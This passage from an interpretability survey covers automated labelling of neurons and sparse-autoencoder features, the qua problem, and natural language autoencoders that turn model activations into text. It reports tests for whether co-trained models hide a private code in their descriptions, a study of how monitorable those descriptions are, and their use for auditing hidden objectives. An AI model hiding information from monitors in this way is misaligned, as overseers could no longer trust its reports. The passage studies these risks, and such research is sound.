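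Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to text. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* (2023) outlines their three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads pieces of text together with a neuron's activity on them and writes an explanation.
2. GPT-4 uses the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each part of a text.
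3. A program compares the predicted activity with the real activity and gives the explanation a score.

GPT-4 supplies the link twice, first when it writes the explanation and again when it applies it. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 (about one in 300) had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test, which required a neuron to be active on all text that referred to the proposed concept and on no other text. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

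The same approach is now standard for SAE features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a typical procedure, in which a language model reads documents from across a feature's range of activity and writes a description of 10 to 20 tokens. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity.

The quality of the labels depends heavily on the labeller. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions from several language models, including those on Neuronpedia, a public platform for explanations of SAE features. They measured generative accuracy, or how reliably another language model can use a description to write text that activates the feature. Their own system, also called SAEExplainer, is a language model that receives the feature's dictionary entry directly. They first trained it on Neuronpedia's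 descriptions, then trained it to prefer descriptions that had led to text activating the feature over plausible ones that had not.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia, GPT-4o-mini | Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, first layer tested | 21.0% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b, second layer tested | 27.8% | 49.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
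| Llama-3.1-8B, first layer tested | 33.9% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second layer tested | 27.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27b, first layer tested | 37.6% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-27b, second layer tested | 16.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly doubled the accuracy for the same Gemma-2-9b features. At the second layer of Gemma-2-27b, even the best descriptions did poorly. The table doesn't separate the possible causes, which include bad labelling and features that no short description fits.

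### Carrying labels to a new model

Naming every feature of every new model takes a lot of work. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) reuse labels from a model whose features are already labelled. Their "concept atlas" is an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a description for each feature. Vision researchers can use CLIP to connect activations to words, but Puri and colleagues note that language models have no ready equivalent.

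They ran 500,000 pieces of text through both the atlas model and a new one, and recorded each feature's highest activity on each piece. This gives a table S for the new model and a table C for the atlas, with one row per text and one column per feature. The best of the five methods that they tested, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the matrix T that minimises

‖S − CTᵀ‖², subject to TTᵀ = I

Each row of T expresses one feature of the new model as a mixture of atlas features. The condition makes the rows perpendicular and equal in length, so no two features of the new model can have the same mixture.

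One test used 454 features of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that already had reliable descriptions. For each feature, they generated text about its concept, measured the atlas's activity on that text, and used T to look for the feature in Llama. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, in which each search scores 1 if the correct feature ranks first, ½ if it ranks second and so on, and the scores are averaged. Procrustes scored 0.97, compared with 0.03 for ordinary linear regression and 0.015 for random ranking.

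A harder test translated a single atlas feature into a direction in the new model and checked whether that direction ranked the same texts highly. Average precision, which is higher when correct texts are near the top of the ranking, was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 by chance. The translation is therefore useful, but it often changes a label's meaning somewhat. When Puri and colleagues translated an atlas feature for chess, the closest feature they found in one version of Llama was active on descriptions of moves, and the closest in another was active on text about chess software.

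These two tests measure whether activity carries over from one model to the other, and they don't use the atlas's labels. The link to words comes from the automated labeller that wrote those labels. The shared text only transfers the labels to the new model, along with the labeller's mistakes.

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and animals

All these methods assume that enough examples will show what a feature means. The philosopher W. V. Quine questioned a similar assumption about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage" (a brief period in a rabbit's existence). Seeing more rabbits doesn't help the linguist choose between these meanings, because whenever a rabbit is in view, its parts and its present stage are too.

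The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether they belong to the same gavagai. Quine replies that the linguist must first translate "same". If the word translated as "same" could also mean "belongs with", a "yes" would fit both "rabbit" and "rabbit part".

Later philosophers, including Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, discussed a related difficulty called the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Someone who points to a rabbit to give a word its meaning is also pointing to a mammal and an animal, so something other than the pointing has to determine whether the word names the creature as a rabbit, as a mammal or as an animal.

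Examples can help with the qua problem but not with Quine's. Suppose a feature is active on 100 photographs of rabbits, and the probe set contains no other animals. "Rabbit", "animal" and "undetached rabbit part" all have an overlap of 1.00 with the feature. If we add 200 photographs of other animals, on which the feature is inactive, the overlap for "animal" falls to 0.33. The other two labels still score 1.00, and no photograph can distinguish between them.

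A method that compares regions can distinguish a rabbit from a specific part of it. If a feature is active only on rabbits' ears, and ears make up a tenth of each rabbit's area, the method will give "ear" an overlap of 1.00 and "rabbit" only 0.10. But all the undetached parts of a rabbit together cover exactly the same pixels as the rabbit, so the method can't separate those two concepts.

The qua problem arises often in practice. Bau and colleagues describe a neuron that their method labelled "crosswalk" and a person labelled "horizontal lines". In text, every word is both a string of letters and a mention of something. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) found a feature that was active on sentences about the football club Ajax, a warship named Ajax and the Greek hero Ajax. They classify it as polysemantic, meaning that it responds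 to several unrelated things, but it could also be described as responding to one thing, the word "Ajax".

### Contrasting and more varied examples

The obvious reply to the qua problem is to look for examples on which the rival labels disagree. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that most activate a feature and proposes four explanations. It then writes new text to test each one, observes the feature's activity, and keeps, rejects or revises the explanation.

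One feature of the language model Qwen3-4b was labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". SAGE also tested a Gemma-2-2b feature related to locks in computer code on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" and found no activity. A feature that Neuronpedia described in terms of land habitats and animals responded mainly to the word "terrestrial".

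Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's procedure at four layers in each of three models, using GPT-5 for both. SAGE had higher generative accuracy in all twelve comparisons, with the biggest difference, 0.67 against 0.12, in the deepest layer tested in GPT-OSS-20b. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a description predicts activity on other text, improved less, by between 0 and 0.18. Each comparison used only ten features, so the individual figures are rough.

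The difference between the two measures matters because generative accuracy does not penalise labels that are too narrow. If a feature is active on all rabbits, every picture an artist makes from the label "white rabbit" will activate it. The label fails only when someone checks it against brown rabbits. SAEExplainer's training has the same bias, since it scores each description by the single text that activates the feature most. For one feature, SAEExplainer replaced the overly broad "web development" with a description of the Dart programming language that listed several names from Dart code. The new label is clearly better, but the test text was full of those same names and would have activated the feature even if the feature also responded to many other things.

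Labels that are too broad are easier to detect if the inactive examples are similar to the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions on both random inactive text and inactive text chosen because another feature with a similar dictionary entry is active on it. Suppose the label "animal" is being tested for a rabbit feature, and 5% of random passages mention an animal. The label will be wrong on only two or three of 50 random inactive passages, but on all of 50 inactive passages about cats and squirrels.

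More varied inputs help with combinations that nobody thought to test. In the wolf and snow example, at least 75 of the 100 active images show both, so at most five show a wolf without snow, and possibly none do. If none do, "wolf on snow" has an overlap between 0.73 and 0.80, which is at least as good as that of "wolf". Testing the feature on ten photographs of wolves on grass would probably show which label fits better, but adding more photographs of wolves on snow would not.

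Such images may be hard to find, but a language model can write about a wolf on a beach as easily as one in the Arctic. However, unusual inputs may differ too much from the data on which the network was trained. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar text, because they may describe only a correlation. Researchers must also still decide how many empty ski slopes to include in the probe set. The overlap score depends on that number, so it is safer to report activity separately for wolves with snow, wolves without snow, and snow without wolves.

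### A preference for simple concepts

No further example can distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", but most people would choose "rabbit" because it is simpler. This is also a reasonable way to choose between feature labels. Two labels that apply to exactly the same inputs predict the same activity, so the shorter one is just as useful to someone who wants to know when the feature will be active. Evidence about how the feature affects the network's output might still favour one label over the other.

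Many naming methods are biased toward simple concepts. A list of 20,000 common English words contains "rabbit" but no entry for undetached rabbit parts, and people who describe images for MILAN use ordinary phrases. MILAN's PMI score works against this bias by subtracting λ log p(d), which rewards specific descriptions that people seldom use. The p(d | E) term favours natural descriptions, and λ sets the balance between the two.

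Simplicity is a poor basis for choosing between labels that predict different activations. "Negative contractions" is a more familiar grammatical category than "the ending of 'can't'", and "grass" is simpler than "grass near animals", but in both cases the simpler label is wrong about when the feature is active. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. English has a short word for snow but none for grass near animals, though both concepts may be equally useful to a network trained on photographs.

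## Describing an activation in text and rebuilding it

Pointing works only if someone or something can judge whether a word fits an input. In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a translation problem in which nobody can make that judgement. Suppose we have a lot of text in English and in Klingon, but no translations between them and no bilingual speakers. A language model trained on both becomes fluent in both. It may have everything it needs to translate, but it was trained only to predict the next word. Christiano asked what objective would reward the model's best attempt at a translation when nobody can check the result.

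He did not expect every Klingon word to have an English equivalent. For a word without one, a good answer would explain as much as possible, for example that the word probably names a small animal similar to a frog.

A common way to train a model without known answers is human feedback, in which people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This fails here because people who do not know Klingon cannot tell which of two English explanations is more accurate.

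Debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a human judge, has a related problem. Suppose one model translates "qapla" as "great success" and the other as "minor success". They could cite sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is only weak evidence, and to interpret it they would have to agree on its other words, which may be just as hard. The models may not even be able to cite their evidence, just as a person who speaks Spanish and English cannot list all the sentences from which they learned what a word means.

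Christiano proposed a way to train a helper model, though he described the idea as a vague hope. A person who knows no Klingon would use the helper to predict the next word of a Klingon text, and the helper would earn a reward when the predictions were good. A helper that explained the words correctly should do well, but so would one that simply told the person which word came next, without teaching them anything about its meaning. The proposal therefore needs a way to favour helpers that explain, and Christiano had no credible method for this.

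Activations pose the same problem, since nobody can look at a long list of numbers and judge whether an English description of it is right. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, resembles Christiano's helper. A second model replaces the person and tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

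An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Only the text passes between them, so it must contain enough information to recover the activation.

Both models start as copies of the target model, which is the model under study. A language model normally converts each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe the activation, which replaces the embedding of one token in the prompt. It then writes four or five short passages totalling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and a simple learned map converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the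 original activation.

Let h be the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the mean.

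Each training step updates both models using the same descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its inputs are the descriptions, its target outputs are the original activations, and each update changes its weights slightly to reduce the error.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because a small change in its weights changes the probability of writing a description, not the description itself. For the open models in the study, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the update makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. If three descriptions of the same activation have errors of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor, which scores the descriptions, stays fixed during this update.

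### Where the English comes from

This objective does not require the descriptions to be in English. A code of random letters would score just as well if the reconstructor learned to decode it. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while FVE kept rising.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each passage and writes a summary listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

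One passage, about Korean history, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing, that the passage was a formal historical narrative, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. Claude never receives the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a language model might be computing, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

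The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser's next-token probabilities from moving far from their values after the warm start. This keeps its style close to the initial one, and the descriptions retain the format of Claude's summaries throughout. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount to FVE, which reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that the researchers evaluated. This training takes a lot of computation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

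The descriptions also became more informative, but sometimes only slightly. The researchers measured this with five tests, each checking for information they knew the activation was likely to contain. In a classification test, accuracy based on descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83% to 86% during the main training, so most of the information this test measures was already in the descriptions after the warm start. The five tests are useful for comparing stages of training, but a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them, so they do not show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the text.

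### Tests for hidden codes

Two models trained together could still develop a private code within readable English, for example by encoding information in the order of the bullet points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each reduced FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. FVE fell much more when they removed contradictory claims or condensed the description to two or three sentences. Both changes discard information, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

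Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A language model not involved in the NLA's training paraphrased descriptions from 60 conversations. Replacing a description with its paraphrase moved the reconstruction a median of 2.1% as far as replacing it with the description of a different activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, but word order also carries meaning in ordinary English. One paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and a reader could not tell which ones from the text. A small part of the NLA's language may therefore follow private conventions, but most of it works as plain English.

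The verbaliser could also help the reconstructor by reproducing the original text. Its descriptions sometimes quote sentences from that text, but they are too short to reproduce the longer passages used in training.

### Editing a description to change the output

If a description contains information that the target model uses, changing the description should let us change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

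The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and calculated the difference:

Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

They then steered the model by replacing its activation h at the line break with

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

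The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. The prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward instruction, and steered the model with the resulting difference between the rebuilt activations. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

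The new word, "penalty", is not a possible answer to the user's request, so the model seems to have responded to the word's meaning. However, the original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the target model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description referred to a work called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined.

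They had some reason to expect an improvement. Deleting a single true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one, which suggested that training might favour true claims. But the results for individual passages were noisy.

Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found a less favourable trend (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). They used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the source text. By the end of training, the text contradicted or failed to support between 77.8% and 83.7% of the claims. For four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released, the range was 76.3% to 92.6%, with the highest figure for Qwen2.5-7B. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the text may not settle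 the matter, but many were clearly false.

In one example, the source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The description correctly identifies the topic as someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames resemble the correct one, but all three names are wrong.

An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose as FVE rose. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss open model. This does not directly contradict the flat rate in the original study, because part of the index measures writing quality, which declined in both studies, and the studies used different models and judges.

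### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such errors are possible because training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor identify which activation is being described, whether or not they are true of it.

They illustrate this with a two-part description. According to the first part, the activation appears on apologetic words such as "unfortunately". According to the second, it represents a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part characterises the activation by stating what it does. If the second part doesn't improve the reconstruction, deleting it wouldn't lower the score. We could also replace it with a false account, for example that the model is estimating the reader's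 social class. The score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction, so a false account could score as well as the true one if it led to a similar reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and proposed that an internal feature for Texas led it to answer "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have refuted their explanation, because a wrong account of the feature would probably have predicted the wrong answer.

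Reconstruction is a weaker test. Suppose an NLA described the activation either as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State", and the reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase. Both descriptions would get the same score, although only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld accept that the example is simplified. A real activation contains more than Texas, and the two phrases would not produce identical reconstructions.

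They also interpret the steering experiments more cautiously. Changing "reward" to "penalty" showed that the activation affects the model's choice of number. But the model may have responded to the added vector much as it would to a new instruction. The result does not establish whether the original activation was a belief about the reward, a representation of the prompt or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer.

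The deletion test leaves a similar gap. Deleting false claims related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims. We would expect this if a claim can help the reconstructor get close to the right activation whether or not it is true. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the test provides no evidence on claims about the model's own processing.

The argument proves that a false description can still give good reconstruction, but not how often this happens. If false descriptions usually led to different activations, FVE would still be a useful guide to accuracy. It is reasonable to hope that they do, since the reconstructor is a copy of the target model and already interprets ordinary English in a similar way.

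In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) varied the summaries used in the warm start of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, every claim in the summaries was implausible. After training, this NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68 compared with 0.70, according to Denamganaï's summary of the study. Training raised its share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%, while the normal NLA's share fell from 21% to 7.6%. A language model judged plausibility, and the experiment used one small target model. Even so, the two NLAs differed so much in plausibility and so little in FVE that a high FVE alone is no reason to believe a description.

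### A line-up of rival descriptions

Denamganaï measured this gap on 40 chatbot conversations, comparing the verbaliser's description of one activation from each with up to eight rival descriptions. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, and the score was that activation's cosine similarity to the real one. This test favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and the scoring uses the real activation, which would mean nothing to a human reader.

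In the first version, the alternatives were descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the original description won all 320 comparisons. In the second, another language model rewrote the original to make one, two or four claims false while leaving at least 96% of the wording unchanged. One rewrite only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Against these rewrites, the original won between 56% and 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When the rewrite had one false claim, the original won 60.2% (95% confidence interval 47.1% to 72.8%), so that result may be no better than chance.

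The following table shows how much the reconstruction error grew when a different text replaced the original description.

| Text used in place of the original description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| The same description with one claim falsified | 0.06° |
| A light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| The description of a different activation | 23.86° |

A true description in slightly different words therefore did more damage than a false one in almost the same words. Geometry helps explain why a false claim has so little effect. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error barely grows. In the same way, someone 22 kilometres from a hut who walks 1.6 kilometres sideways ends up only about 60 metres further from it.

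The reconstructor does seem to respond weakly to truth. The original won 60.2% of comparisons against deliberate falsehoods, but only 48% to 51% when Denamganaï swapped single words without deliberately making a claim false. These figures are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment also assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found no support for 92.6% of the claims made by a released NLA for the same target model. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" would not make a true description false, and there would be no reason to expect the original to do better. Some of the near-chance result may therefore reflect errors in the originals. A fairer test would use descriptions that had been checked against the conversation.

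Denamganaï tested one NLA, and only on claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Claims about what the model plans or intends might be more or less accurate, but testing them would require another way of knowing this. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who had independently developed a similar method, earlier found the same contrast between identifying an activation and describing it. His method's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at recognising their properties.

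### Which claims are more reliable

Many descriptions are wrong in detail but right about the general subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sorted claims by specificity and found that the text supported claims about themes more often than claims about names or quotations. They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage, and found that claims appearing in several of the resulting descriptions were more likely to be true than those appearing only once. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking any important conclusion by another method.

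This approach helped the researchers explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. The same happened in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. These examples support the descriptions much more strongly than their reconstruction score could.

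Themes have limits as evidence, however. "Trademark" and "copyright" belong to the same theme, so a reader who follows this advice would have to ignore the difference. A theme can also recur because the verbaliser repeats a mistake, since nearby activations are often similar. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use NLAs, such as in auditing a model for hidden objectives.

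They propose a check that uses the NLA's own steering method. A researcher would edit only a description's claim about what the activation does, then run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the score does not support that claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. They also want NLA reports to separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and to state how often the verbaliser makes verifiably false claims. Uses with more serious consequences would require stricter testing.

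Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide evidence that descriptions do follow the content of activations. They used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took a target model's activations for the first three words and calculated

h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

then gave the result to the verbaliser. Across four target models, the description named the expected fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases when the activations came from the words' own positions. It almost never mentioned the word that they had subtracted. When they kept only the analogies in which the activation for "woman" alone, or its equivalent, never led the verbaliser to mention the fourth word, it still did so in 77% to 82% of cases.

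The combined activation did not come from any text, so the verbaliser cannot have been summarising a passage about queens. It could have completed the analogy from its own knowledge of the words, but its answers clearly depended on which activations the researchers added and subtracted. This is good evidence that an NLA can identify the concepts in an activation. However, the verbaliser can name "queen" without correctly describing how the target model uses the concept, so Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies to claims about that use.

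### A different reward

Lek and colleagues propose changing the reward. They point out that the standard one overlooks some of the information in a description. Many different activations may fit the same description, and the reconstructor has to give a single answer. With activations of length 1, its smallest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Information that leaves this average unchanged earns no reward.

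Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this down to east or west gives half the information needed to identify the direction. But east and west average to zero, and so do all four directions together, so the expected error is 2 with or without the description.

Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The noisy copy is

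x = ah + bε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor has to work out which part of x is noise, as image generators based on diffusion do with pictures. If the true direction is east and the noisy copy lies between east and north, the description "east or west" rules out north and reduces the error. The reward combines the errors across many levels of noise, from copies that are almost all noise to copies that are almost clean. In this example, the description earns an additional reward of about log 2, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

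The table compares the two rewards on the same target models. Classification accuracy measures how well another language model could identify properties of the source text from the description alone.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard reward | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
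| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Under the standard reward, the share of claims that were unsupported and the share of text they occupied rose by up to 11 percentage points after the warm start. Under Flow-NLA, both stayed near or below their initial levels. Flow-NLA's descriptions also had fewer writing defects and remained about as useful for classification, but were slightly less useful for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. All these scores come from an automated judge, and Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may account for part of the improvement.

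Even with Flow-NLA, the source text did not support most of the claims. The new reward still measures how well a description predicts the activation, so it can reward a false claim that helps the reconstructor. Training could instead reward agreement with the source text, but Lek and colleagues warn that this would draw descriptions away from what the activation alone reveals. Denamganaï suggests adding falsified descriptions to the training and rewarding the pair for telling them apart from the true one, but has not yet tested this.

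## Features for which there is no word

Features and words can fail to correspond in four ways. Several features may share one word, one feature may need several words, a feature may cover parts of several human categories, or people may have no concept for what a feature represents.

### Mismatches between features and words

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features that indicate a token's first letter, which is always known. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2b, one feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L", so "starts with L" described both. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is common in larger dictionaries, where separate features for algebra and geometry may replace a single feature for mathematics. Splitting does little harm, since the features are easy to find and a longer phrase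 can distinguish them.

In another SAE, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Switching off feature 1085 on "short" changed the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the feature's dictionary entry that represents "starts with S". Feature 1085 therefore needs two labels, "short" and "starts with S". Feature 6510 doesn't match the ordinary category of words that start with S, because it leaves out "short" and any other S-words that the SAE treats the same way.

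Absorption occurs because SAE training penalises total activity. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s and w are perpendicular vectors of length 1, s represents "starts with S", and w represents the word itself. An SAE with separate entries for s and w needs a total activity of 2 to reconstruct it. A single entry halfway between them, (s + w)/√2, needs only √2, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the single entry. The "starts with S" entry must then stay inactive on "short", or the SAE would count s twice.

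Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they were active independently, but absorption appeared when one was active only when another was. It also appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it. A simple classifier trained on the same activations could still identify the first letter of "short", so the odd boundary comes from the SAE, not the language model.

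Mismatches between features and words can also occur in networks without an SAE. *Translating between Latent Spaces* describes networks that compress pictures of clothing into a few numbers and then rebuild the pictures from those numbers. In one network, the direction that made a shoe taller also made it brighter, and attempts to separate the two failed. In others, some combinations of these numbers produced images of something half T-shirt and half trousers.

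The clearest candidates for concepts that people lack come from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept White's advantage. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board. They say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

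### Forcing a word onto every feature

A one-to-one matching can assign the word "the" to only one feature, so it would mislabel at least a hundred of the "the" features that Bricken and colleagues found.

The errors can also spread to features that have their own word. Suppose the model in the original bread and butter example has a fifth feature, f5, that also responds to bread, and the vocabulary gains the word "violin". The similarity of f5 is 0.90 to f3, 0.76 to f4, 0.48 to f1 and 0.12 to f2. The similarity of "violin" is 0.05 to both "bread" and "butter" and 0.10 to both "knife" and "road". The table compares the best one-to-one assignment with the best assignment when the method may leave features without a word, at a fixed penalty c for each.

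| Feature | Correct word | Best one-to-one assignment | Best assignment with one feature left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | knife | road | knife |
| f2 | road | violin | road |
| f3 | bread | bread | bread |
| f4 | butter | knife | butter |
| f5 | bread | butter | none |
| Sum of squared differences | | 0.7092 | 0.0018 + c |

Features f3, f4 and f5 are closely related, so the one-to-one assignment gives them the three most closely related words, "bread", "butter" and "knife". This leaves "road" for the knife feature and "violin" for the road feature. Four of the five labels are wrong, although the vocabulary has the correct word for every feature.

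With any c between about 0.002 and 0.7, the method leaves out f5 and names the other four features correctly. If c is much lower, it may leave out features that it could have named, and if c is higher, it returns to the bad assignment. Letting two features share a word would work even better here, since f5 does mean bread.

A blank label is hard to interpret, because the feature could be a duplicate, a concept that people lack or the result of noisy measurements. Allowing blank labels also doesn't solve absorption. The method would probably label feature 6510 "starts with S" because that fits well enough, but the label would still be wrong about "short".

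### When one model's concepts determine another's

Two models can make the same predictions with different concepts. Squires and Ravikumar give an example in which a network is in state u half the time and state v the other half. One explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Another is that one concept is present 75% of the time and produces u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a second concept is present the other 25% of the time and always produces v. Both explanations fit the observations perfectly, and renaming the concepts doesn't turn one into the other.

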